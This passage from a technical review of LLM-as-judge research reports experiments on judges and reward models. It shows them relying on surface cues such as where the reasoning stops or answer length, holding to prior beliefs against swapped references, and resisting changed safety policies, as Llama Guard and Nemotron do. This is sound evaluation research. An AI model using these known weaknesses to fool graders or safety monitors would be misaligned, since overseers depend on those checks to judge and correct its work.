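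These averages can hide large effects on single criteria. On harmlessness, the average correlation rose from 0.49 with the generic request to 0.93 with the full rubric.

Even a true null result could mean either that the judge already shares the rubric's standard or that it didn't apply the rubric, and agreement with human ratings can't always distinguish the two. Murugadoss and colleagues tested mostly general-purpose judges. At the hospital, an engineer could remove the rubric from the input to both the base model and the tuned judge. If only the tuned judge still scored as the physicians do, it would have learned their standard from the labels.

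### A judge that learned where the reasoning stops

An experiment on failure attribution gives more direct evidence that a shortcut comes from the task labels. In this task, a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Tianyang Xu and Jing Gao examined 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game. Each run has 30 steps and one deliberate error, which the benchmark's developers created by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. The later steps contain no written reasoning, so the reasoning stops at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. The remaining run has no reasoning at all.

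A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning as the error is right 99.7% of the time, without using any of the text. The wording of the reasoning is a separate cue. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found the error in all 311 runs, but in only 21.2% of them when the reasoning was removed. GPT-4.1, as a zero-shot judge, found 58.8% of the errors. A judge could therefore get a perfect score without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure, checking each step against the rest of the run.

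To see what judges learn from these labels, Xu and Gao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B with LoRA, using two random seeds for each. They tested every judge on tasks it hadn't seen in training. All four judges scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1.

They then moved the point where the reasoning stops without moving the error. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote a sentence of task-related reasoning for every empty field after the error, so that the reasoning continued to step 30.

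| Judge | Original runs (%) | Reasoning added after the error (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before fine-tuning | 5.5 | 6.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned (two seeds) | 100.0 / 99.7 | 2.3 / 0.6 | −97.7 / −99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 51.4 | 46.9 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned (two seeds) | 99.7 / 99.7 | 64.0 / 68.8 | −35.7 / −30.9 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 58.8 | 54.7 | −4.2 |
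| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 57.2 | 48.2 | −9.0 |

Adding the same text lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.5 points before fine-tuning and by 31 to 36 points afterwards. Only the fine-tuning differed, so the extra dependence on the surface cue came from training on the labels. The labels correctly marked the step containing the error, but the model learned a shortcut from them because the benchmark's method of creating errors had linked the right answer to the end of the reasoning.

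The gap between 4.5 and 31 points somewhat exaggerates the effect, because a judge that starts at 51% can gain right answers as well as lose them, while one that starts near 100% can only lose them. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B lost 28 (18%) of the 159 right answers it had given at the end of the reasoning, and new right answers made up for about half of the loss. After fine-tuning, it lost 36% of its right answers with one seed and 31% with the other. Fine-tuning therefore roughly doubled the share of right answers lost to the added text.

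The 1.5B model got too few answers right before fine-tuning for its losses to be informative. But it is very unlikely to have inherited a strong habit of naming the last step with reasoning, because that habit alone would have scored 99.7% and the model started at 5.5%. The base model still mattered, since after training on the same labels, the 1.5B judges depended on the cue almost completely and the 8B judges only partly. The two models come from different Qwen generations, so size may not be the only reason for this difference.

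### Depending on a cue without following it

Xu and Gao also measured whether a judge's answer moves along with the cue. Write $f(X)$ for the judge's answer on run $X$, $c(X)$ for the step that the cue points to, and $\tau(X)$ for the altered run. The measure uses only a set $D$ of runs, those in which the judge originally named the cue's step and the alteration made the cue point to a different one. Cue following is the share of these runs in which the judge names the cue's new step:

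$$\mathcal{F}(f, c, \tau) = \Pr\big[f(\tau(X)) = c(\tau(X)) \mid X \in D\big]$$

A judge that always named the last step with reasoning would have a rate of 100%. The highest rate among the four tuned judges was 8.4%, or 26 of 310 answers that moved to step 30. The judges had lost up to 99 points, but this rate alone would suggest that they hardly used the cue.

The formula assumes that the judge uses the cue exactly as the researchers defined it. A judge might instead have learned to detect the change from steps with reasoning to steps without. Once all 30 steps have reasoning, that cue has disappeared rather than moved, and the judge's answer could land almost anywhere. In the experiment, every answer that the tuned judges lost moved to a step after the error, but only a few landed on step 30. Most of the 1.5B judges' lost answers landed on step 29, and the median for the 8B judges was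 step 25.

Xu and Gao found similar evidence with a simpler alteration, filling the empty fields with one generic sentence about the run continuing. The 1.5B judges' accuracy fell by 30 and 59 points, yet none of the tuned judges' answers moved to step 30. The 8B judges lost 41 correct answers with one seed and 4 with the other, and all of these moved to the step right after the error, where the generic sentence first appears. These judges seem to have still been locating the end of the original reasoning, but one step late. The experiment doesn't establish which rule the judges had learned, but it shows why such tests should report the change in accuracy as well as how often answers follow the cue.

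### What the controls rule out

The added text could have hurt the judges for reasons unrelated to where the reasoning stops, such as the sentence being unfamiliar. Xu and Gao therefore tested one tuned judge of each size with the generic sentence placed before the error, which leaves the end of the reasoning in place. Neither judge lost any accuracy. This is strong evidence against such other reasons in the case of the 1.5B judge, which had lost 59 points when the sentence came after the error. The evidence is weak for the 8B judge because it had lost only 1.3 points.

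They also had DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrase the reasoning at the faulty step or, for comparison, at the step before it. Neither change moved the tuned judges' accuracy by more than 0.7 points, so the judges didn't rely on the exact phrasing. The paraphrases preserved the reasoning's claims, so the judges could still have relied on those. The paraphrases also left the wording cue in place, since the word-based classifier still found the error in 273 of 285 paraphrased runs. The judges did need the reasoning, because without it the accuracy of the four tuned judges fell to between 8% and 16%.

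A third possibility is that some of the added sentences looked like errors. The word-based classifier can't detect where the reasoning stops, so its losses give a rough estimate of this effect. It lost 9 points on the runs with added task-related reasoning, far less than any tuned judge lost.

All 311 errors came from one agent and were created by one method, so the experiment can't show how common such shortcuts are. Other failure-attribution benchmarks have labels that are easy to predict from surface cues. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of failures on the τ-bench benchmark have a decisive step that can be verified by replaying the run. The rest are labeled by convention. When most failures are labeled this way, the label nearly always marks the point where the agent gives up, so a judge could score very well just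 by naming the last step. On the verified failures, position predicts the label little better than chance. A judge fine-tuned on all the labels could learn to name the last step, but these results are about the labels, not about any judge trained on them.

### Residual accuracy

If a cue predicts most but not all labels, the cases where it fails can show what else a judge is able to do. Residual accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the cases that a cue-only predictor gets wrong. In the earlier invented test of 100 pairs, where the cue was length, residual accuracy is 0% for the judge that always picks the longer answer and about 80% for the judge that assesses the medical content.

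The overall scores hide the difference because gains and losses cancel. If $G$ is the share of all cases that only the judge gets right and $L$ the share that only the cue-based predictor gets right, then

$$\text{accuracy of judge} - \text{accuracy of predictor} = G - L$$

For the judge that assesses content, $G$ and $L$ are both 16%.

Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that reads only the words of the current step. They used AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes deliberate errors with failures that agents made on their own. Each was right on 82 of 163 failures, but both were right on only 36 of the same ones. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed, a residual accuracy of 56.8%. It had been given no task labels, so this ability came from its earlier training. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the deliberate errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but on only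 20.0% of the natural ones, compared with 54.5%. The tie therefore depended on the benchmark's mix of the two kinds of error.

Residual accuracy was no use for the ALFAgent runs because there were almost no runs left to measure it on. The rule based on where the reasoning stops failed on one run, and the word-based classifier failed on none. When a cue is that reliable, researchers have to break its link to the label themselves, as Xu and Gao did by adding text.

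### Counterfactual sensitivity in reward models

A reward model's score can move a long way without changing which answer wins, so a test of altered inputs should record both. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, do this during training. They take the preferred answer in each pair and apply simple rules that normalise surface features such as formatting, wordiness and tone while keeping the main content. The prompt and the rejected answer stay the same. Let $m$ be the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one and $m_k$ the lead of its $k$-th altered version. The margin change and the preference flip are

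$$\Delta_k = |m - m_k|, \qquad F_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_k < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sensitivity score $s$ averages both over the $K$ altered versions, with $\mu$ setting the penalty for flips:

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k + \mu\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k$$

Each pair then gets a weight of $\max(0.1,\, 1 - s)$ in the Bradley-Terry loss. If an answer leads by 1.2 points before its only alteration and by 0.9 after, $s$ is 0.3 and the pair keeps 70% of its weight. If the lead instead falls to −0.1, the pair keeps the minimum of 10%.

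Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer3's preference data, with and without this weighting. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues are a poor guide to quality, the weighting raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4B model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8B model. Overall accuracy rose by 4.1 points for the 4B model and 2.0 for the 8B. If random guessing gets half of the hard pairs right, the weighting only raised the 4B model from below chance to chance. Its lower score without the weighting was presumably because surface features led it to choose the wrong answer.

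The improvement suggests that the way the labels entered training affected how much the judge relied on surface features, but it doesn't show where that reliance began. Formatted answers may have won more often in the preference data, or Qwen3's features may have made formatting easy to reward, or both. Other debiasing methods have the same limitation. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute the biases to the preference data and add a penalty that reduces the information about length, format or flattery in the judge's activations. But the penalty would also act on a preference inherited from the base model, so its success wouldn't confirm that the biases came from the data.

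Measuring sensitivity before training is uninformative, because a new scalar head gives no meaningful scores. When Liu and colleagues fixed the weights using scores from before training, accuracy on the hard pairs was 38.5%, compared with 41.3% from ordinary training.

An engineer could instead train a second reward model from the same base on pairs in which the formatted answer wins exactly half the time. If altering the format flips its preferences about as often as it flips the original judge's, the reliance on format probably came from the base model. If flips become much rarer, it probably came from the imbalance in the original labels. The comparison should use flips on pairs that both judges initially got right, because margin changes depend on the scale of each judge's scores and $F_k$ also counts pairs in which the judge already preferred the rejected answer.

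## Inputs that contradict what the judge already believes

Removing a rubric doesn't always show whether a judge ignores it or would apply the same standard without it. An experimenter can distinguish the two by rewriting the input so that it requires a different verdict from the one the judge's prior favours. Suppose a hospital's protocol names a different first-choice drug from the one in most textbooks. An answer that follows the protocol should pass, and a judge that fails it is relying on earlier training instead of its instructions.

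For questions of fact, an experimenter can identify the model's prior by asking it directly and treating its answer as its belief. Most published tests of this kind used prompted judges with no task labels, so they measure the prior before fine-tuning but not how much of it remains afterwards.

### Swapping the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, had judges read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and say whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The team then replaced the true reference with a wrong one and wrote a candidate to match each. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the reference changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an actor. This gives four pairings:

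| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict | Verdict from the judge's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Correct | Correct |
| Original | Swapped | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Swapped | Original | Incorrect | Correct |
| Swapped | Swapped | Correct | Incorrect |

Write $o$ for original and $s$ for swapped, and let $p_{ab}$ be the share of questions on which the judge gives the right verdict with reference $a$ and candidate $b$. Accuracy under each reference is the average over its two pairings, and the reference-polarity accuracy gap (RPAG) is the loss caused by the swap:

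$$\text{RPAG} = \frac{p_{oo} + p_{os}}{2} - \frac{p_{so} + p_{ss}}{2}$$

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that uses only its own knowledge, if that knowledge is right, scores 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones. A judge that rejects every candidate also has a gap of zero, because it scores 50% under both references, so the gap has to be read together with accuracy.

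Lee and colleagues tested 13 prompted judges on four sets of questions. A random swap replaced the correct reference answer with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name. A plausible swap replaced it with a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. The losses were largest with random swaps on SciQ, a set of 1,000 science questions. All figures below are percentages.

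| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Rejected the original answer under the swapped reference | Accepted the matching answer under the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 91.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 24.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.7 |
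| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 74.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 98.8 |

The last two columns show that judges can reach similar accuracies by making opposite errors. GPT-4o did use the swapped reference, since it usually rejected the original answer, which was wrong under that reference. But it also rejected 86% of the answers that matched the reference, as if a candidate had to agree with both the reference and the facts. The small reasoning model mostly accepted a candidate that agreed with either. A judge that always followed one of these rules would score exactly 50%. Llama-3.3-70B accepted the original answer more than half the time and also rejected the answer that matched the reference more than half the time, which is closest to grading from its own knowledge.

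Random swaps often produce absurd references, which a judge might reasonably take for mistakes in the data. With plausible swaps on the same questions, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points instead of 48.7, and Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.2 instead of 59.8. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference cut its loss on random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1, so an unclear instruction explains less than half of the loss.

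Asking GPT-4o to reason before answering raised the loss to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o overrode the reference with outside knowledge in its written reasoning. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the right answer should be Shere Khan and marked as incorrect the candidate that matched the reference.

### Whether belief causes the failure

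To test whether the conflict with the judge's belief caused the gap, the team collected questions from another dataset, NQ-Open, on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap nearly vanished, which shows that replacing a reference doesn't by itself cause it.

This version is weaker evidence that belief decides the verdict. Here the original reference contradicts the judge's belief, so a judge that followed its belief should have been less accurate with the original references than with the swapped ones, but the two accuracies were almost equal. One explanation is that a judge's beliefs are weak on questions it gets wrong, so it follows whichever reference it is given.

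Other results suggest that the strength of a belief matters. The gaps were small on questions about facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly, and larger on questions about stable facts. Swapping in a famous person's name also hurt the judges' performance more than swapping in an obscure one. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because judges know more about famous people, and so know more that contradicts the false reference.

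### Larger judges and reasoning judges

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem, though their results support this only for model size. On SciQ with random swaps, the loss grew from 42.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 49.3 for the 32B model and 57.6 for the 72B. A larger model may know more science and so have more knowledge that conflicts with a false reference.

The conclusion doesn't hold as well for capacity in a broader sense. GPT-5, the newest judge in the test, lost 2.3 points on the same questions and at most 2.8 in any of the eight combinations of dataset and swap. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Size helped a great deal among the Qwen3 reasoning models, since the 4B version lost 40.0 points. Training a model to reason seems to have had a different effect from prompting GPT-4o to reason,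 though the two Qwen3-30B versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

A developer who fine-tunes a small open model therefore can't assume that the model will start with GPT-5's ability to follow a reference that contradicts what it already believes.

### Arguments the judge agrees with

A judge's factual beliefs can also affect verdicts that aren't supposed to depend on them. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate how persuasive an argument was from 1 to 7. One model gave a 1 to the claim "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and a 6 to the same sentence with "cannot" in place of "can". Neither sentence offers any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

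The team compared many such claims with their negations. Negations of harmful claims scored higher than the claims themselves, by an average that ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest gap in any condition was 3.4 points. The effect persisted across four versions of the prompt, including one that told the judge to rate rhetoric regardless of agreement. In 88% of the failures where a bare claim scored at least 5, the written explanation mentioned that evidence was missing.

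Essay grading gave similar but much less uniform results. When the team changed only the conclusion of a well-written essay to a harmful one, Gemma-2-9B lowered its score by 3.40 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 0.24. A developer can't assume a preference found in one task will be equally strong in another.

The experiments also give some evidence about where the prior came from. Zahraei and colleagues tested copies of Tulu 3 from three stages of its training. For misinformation, the gap under one prompt was 2.44 points after supervised fine-tuning, 3.29 after training on preference pairs, and 3.14 after reinforcement learning. Preference training had therefore strengthened the tendency before anyone used the model as a judge. There is no result for the pretrained model, so we can't tell how much of the 2.44-point gap came from pretraining.

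### New facts and new safety policies

In safety judging, an experimenter can change the written policy, since there is no reference answer to swap. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, ten general-purpose and three fine-tuned for safety. They tested separately whether a judge uses new information about a request and whether it follows a new policy.

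Let $v(x_i, s)$ be a judge's verdict, safe or unsafe, on request $x_i$ under policy $s$, and let $\#$ stand for the number of requests, out of $N$, that meet a condition. Context-sensitivity is the share of verdicts that change when the experimenter adds an explanation $c_i$ to the request:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{\#\{\,i : v(x_i + c_i,\, s) \neq v(x_i,\, s)\,\}}{N}$$

Steerability is the share that change when the request, with any added context, stays the same and the policy changes from $s$ to $s'$:

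$$\text{Steerability} = \frac{\#\{\,i : v(x_i,\, s) \neq v(x_i,\, s')\,\}}{N}$$

Both formulas count every change, right or wrong, so they need an accuracy measure beside them.

For the first test, human annotators wrote 194 English requests around slang and events from after July 2024, about when many of the judges' training data ended. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are right, by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. Explanations taken from other requests did not notably lower the score. On 779 requests in four other languages, correct explanations did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew the regional terms.

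Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests containing rare words, which Alloula and colleagues use as a rough sign that a judge has little prior knowledge. This measure fails when a common phrase takes on a new meaning. For example, "learn Chinese" has become an insult for athletes who play badly, and explaining this to the judges didn't change any of their verdicts on a request that used it.

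The second test used policies that conflicted with the judge's prior. The standard policy allowed neutral information on sensitive topics and banned harmful content about them. Under one variant, all mentions of self-harm were safe and all sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources. On the multilingual requests, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed under these policies, but on average only 5% did. Removing the standard policy had changed accuracy by no more than 0.02, so measuring agreement with human labels under that policy would not have revealed the problem.

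The judges could follow unusual rules that didn't conflict with a prior about safety. When the policy defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges correctly classified more than 95% of a set of sports and other harmless texts. Alloula and colleagues then kept the two changed safety policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "2" and "1" and removed all mention of safety. This more than doubled the share of verdicts that changed.

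Changing more verdicts did not always improve accuracy. Alloula and colleagues report ten comparisons of accuracy under the two changed policies, across three datasets. The neutral labels raised average accuracy in eight of them, in one case from 57.5% to 68.1%. In one of the other two, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about what guessing would give. The two prompts also differed in more than their labels. The neutral version stated which category applied under each topic, while the safety version defined levels of severity and specified which level counted as unsafe. Some of the added flexibility may have come from the plainer layout.

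### The judges already fine-tuned for safety

The averages cover 13 judges, including three that their developers had fine-tuned on safety labels. Meta made Llama Guard 4 from a pruned version of Llama 4 Scout. NVIDIA made its Nemotron safety judge by training Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on a partly synthetic, multilingual set of safe and unsafe examples. OpenAI made GPT-OSS-safeguard-20b by training GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning to label text under a policy.

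Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse than the other judges when the policy banned only ball sports. Nemotron also got more than 15% of verdicts wrong on harmful requests that it had to pass because they didn't mention a ball sport. Alloula and colleagues think safety training gave the two judges stronger priors, and that their developers may have deliberately made them resist changed instructions. But the two Claude models and the small Tiny Aya model, which aren't specialised for safety, also got more than 15% of verdicts wrong on those harmful requests.

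A judge that responds rigidly to a new policy can still be sensitive to the rest of its prompt. Nemotron was consistently the judge most likely to change its verdict when the team added context, relevant or not. Across all the judges, sensitivity to context was not reliably related to steerability. This fits the team's suggestion that knowledge of words comes mainly from pretraining and the boundary between safe and unsafe mainly from later safety training, though they didn't test the two stages separately.

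Anyone who deploys Llama Guard or Nemotron under a new policy gets the resistance as part of the judge's starting prior. The developer who trained the judge can learn whether the resistance came from the base model or the task labels only by comparing the judge with its base model. Alloula and colleagues tested both GPT-OSS-20b and its safeguard version, but as separate judges rather than a before-and-after pair. The safeguard version isn't among the judges they single out for failing the sports test. Training on policies may have kept it flexible, or GPT-OSS may have been flexible already.

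### Reversing a rubric's numbers or its meaning

Judges also have priors about what numbers mean, as Janusko and colleagues found when Llama 3.1 8B partly inverted their toxicity scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this kind of error by reversing a rubric's numbering and keeping its descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They converted each reversed score $s^r$ back to the usual scale:

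$$\tilde{s}^r = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s^r$$

On a five-point scale, a reversed score of 1 becomes 5. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same converted score as before. Judges also disagree with themselves when they score the same answer twice, so the team subtracted the agreement between the normal and reversed rubrics, $A_{\text{flip}}$, from the agreement between two runs of the normal rubric, $A_{\text{floor}}$:

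$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

Correcting for how often each model repeats its own scores changes the comparison. On summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement across the two rubrics, 0.81 and 0.82. But Gemma repeated its own scores 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86%, so reversing the scale lowered agreement by 0.17 for Gemma and only 0.04 for GPT-5.4.

Kim and colleagues tested seven prompted judges on five benchmarks. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations and zero in the other, and it reached 0.25 for GPT-4o mini on summaries. These judges did respond to the reversal. A judge that kept giving its old numbers would agree with itself only on answers that scored 3, while GPT-4o mini still agreed with itself on 65% of the summaries. The measure also counts a one-point difference as a full disagreement.

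Averaging the normal and converted scores improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, but only by 0.003 to 0.040 in rank correlation. A mistaken prior about the scale's direction should also be among the easiest errors to correct, with a few labels or a different numbering.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a harder test by reversing the meaning of the rubric. They took 1,000 health conversations with criteria written by clinicians and had a model rewrite each criterion to demand the opposite. The answers stayed the same, so every verdict should have reversed. The prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

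A strong prior is only one possible reason for the first test's result. When the team kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the same judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Either the judge often missed a change that didn't conflict with its prior, or the rewritten answers were not true opposites. The second test therefore makes the first much weaker evidence that the judge was holding to its prior.

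A rubric can also state how to combine several criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests judges with five pass-or-fail criteria and a rule that they must decline to choose when each answer wins on some of them. It reports 577 cases in which a judge chose anyway and kept its choice when the answers swapped places. In every case, the judge chose the answer that passed more criteria. The judges apparently fell back on counting, which is a sensible method for many rubrics but not for this one.

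### Before and after fine-tuning

No published study appears to have run one of these conflict tests on the same judge before and after training it on ordinary task labels. The failure-attribution experiment made that before-and-after comparison, but it moved a surface cue instead of contradicting a belief.

Zahraei and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising an invented person, Soriel Anvik. The model's persuasiveness score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training another copy on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most striking examples, and the average shifts were about 1.0 to 1.7 points. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can create a belief that distorts verdicts. But the model was trained on texts about a subject, for at least 40 passes, and not on verdicts.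 The result is most relevant to a hospital that trains a model on its own documents and then uses it to judge arguments about the hospital's treatments.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained a judge on verdicts that depend on the policy. They started from Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, already a fine-tuned safety judge, and used 10,939 examples of AI agents' behaviour. Some examples repeated the same behaviour under a different policy that changed the correct verdict. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 89.3% on new examples and from 51.6% to 71.8% on DynaBench, a separate test.

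Labels can evidently teach a judge to apply a policy it reads in the prompt, but it is less clear that they overcame a contrary prior. *SafePyramid* (2026) explains that developers usually train such judges on a fixed list of risks, whereas DynaBench includes rules such as "Never use emojis". The original judge caught under 2% of DynaBench's violations, perhaps because it had no standard for rules outside its list. Feng and colleagues don't separate rules that contradict the original judge's standard from rules for which it had no standard.

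*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares six fine-tuned judges with their base models and finds that most became more consistent after fine-tuning. But a judge that always followed its prior would be perfectly consistent, so the result doesn't show whether the judges became more likely to depart from their priors.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. An engineer asks the base model a set of questions without references, then builds the four pairings for each question the model answers confidently and correctly. The base model judges all four. The engineer then trains one copy on ordinary cases, in which the reference is true, and another on the same number of cases, of which, say, a fifth have false references. Both copies then judge the four pairings for questions that appeared in neither training set.

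The first copy might improve very little. In ordinary cases, the judge reaches the same verdict whether it follows the reference or its own knowledge, so the labels don't distinguish between the two. The cases with false references would act like the counterexamples in the experiments by Lovering and colleagues. How many a judge needs could depend on how easy it is to tell from the base model's features whether an answer matches the reference, compared with whether it is true.

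The engineer would also have to ask both copies the original questions again, without a reference. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that it can be hard to teach language models to reason against their stored knowledge through simple fine-tuning, which often damages that knowledge. A judge might therefore accept a false reference because it has learned to follow references or because it has lost the right answer. Suppose the untuned judge follows its own knowledge in 60% of conflict cases and the tuned one in 20%. If the tuned judge still answers the original questions correctly, it has learned to set that knowledge aside. If it now gets many of them wrong, it has lost some of that knowledge, and the hospital may miss mistaken references.

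## Probes on the activations of frozen judges

A judge that gives the wrong verdict may still have computed the information needed for the right one. For a question of fact, an engineer can check this by asking the judge directly. This is harder for qualities such as coherence or sound reasoning, because there is no short answer to ask for. Researchers can instead freeze the judge and train a probe to look for the information in its activations.

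### What the labels can and cannot change

The researcher runs the judge on each labelled case and saves its activations at one layer, often at the last token before the verdict. Write $h(x)$ for this list of numbers. A linear probe converts it into the probability that the answer is acceptable:

$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big)$$

Logistic regression finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. With 4,096 activations per case and 300 labels, a linear probe without a penalty can almost always fit even random labels perfectly, so only its accuracy on held-out cases is informative.

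Training on the labels changes only $w$ and $b$, not $h(x)$. If the base model produces the same activations for a sound answer and an unsound one, the probe can't distinguish them, however many labels it is trained on.

Suppose $h(x)$ contains just two numbers, one for soundness and one for length. Labels from physicians who reward soundness might give $w = (2, 0)$, and labels from people who want short answers might give $w = (0, -2)$. The labels determine which feature counts and in which direction. Reversing all the physicians' labels would reverse the sign of $w$, and the probe would predict the reversed labels just as accurately. An accurate probe is therefore evidence that the base model computed something relevant to the labels, but not that it ranked answers as the labelers did.

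### Decoding, influence and use

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse. A label is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. Activations have causal influence if editing them changes the verdict. The judge uses the decoded information if its own verdict depends on it.

A probe might detect from the activations that an answer gives the wrong drug dose, even if the judge based its verdict on the answer's length. An experimenter might then strengthen the activations linked to wrong doses and see the judge reject the answer. This would show that the edit can change the verdict, but not that the judge normally relies on the dose. Mukherjee and Sitaram provide evidence that information can be decoded from a judge's activations and that editing those activations can change its verdict, but they leave open whether the judge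 normally uses that information.

### Fifty judges and misleading answers

The study covers 64 open-weight models, including 50 generative judges tested on eight benchmarks of human-labelled pairs. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the worse answer in each pair looks better on the surface. Each judge assessed every pair in both orders, and the team averaged the two results to cancel any preference for the first or second answer. These averaged verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, below chance, while probes on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. On LLMBar's easy pairs, the judges had a median accuracy of 89%.

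The probes had an advantage because they were trained on other labelled pairs from the same set. From those pairs they could learn that the shorter answer usually wins, and always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the effect of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and retrained the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels, so about half of the probes' original accuracy above chance had depended on the surface features.

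The remaining half could still include surface features that the team didn't measure, which could make 68.6% too high. But removing everything associated with length can also remove some information about quality, which could make it too low. A simpler check on a subset of pairs balanced for length supports the main result. The probe scored 68.4% on these pairs, and the averaged verdict scored 48.2%.

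Before the probe was trained on its labels, these judges apparently had features that helped identify the better answer, as well as a tendency to choose the worse one. The labels determined which features the probe relied on, including answer length, which was linked to the right answer in the benchmark.

### A length-only classifier predicts the gain

To predict where a probe would help, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a classifier on only the lengths of the two answers. Its accuracy on held-out pairs measures how well length predicts a benchmark's human labels. They compared this accuracy with the gain from a small probe based on the logit lens, which applies the judge's own final output step to the activations at each layer to get an early reading of the verdict. The lens probe learns how to weigh these readings. The activation probe, which produced the 84.6%, uses a compressed version of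 the activations themselves. All figures below are percentages correct, averaged over the 50 judges except in the length-only column.

| Benchmark | Length only | Averaged verdict | Lens probe | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
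| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

Across the eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between length-only accuracy and the lens probe's gain over the raw, single-order verdict was 0.90. The benchmarks rank in the same order by gain over the averaged verdict, so the correlation isn't just an effect of cancelling position bias. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where length hardly predicts the label, the lens probe did slightly worse than the averaged verdict.

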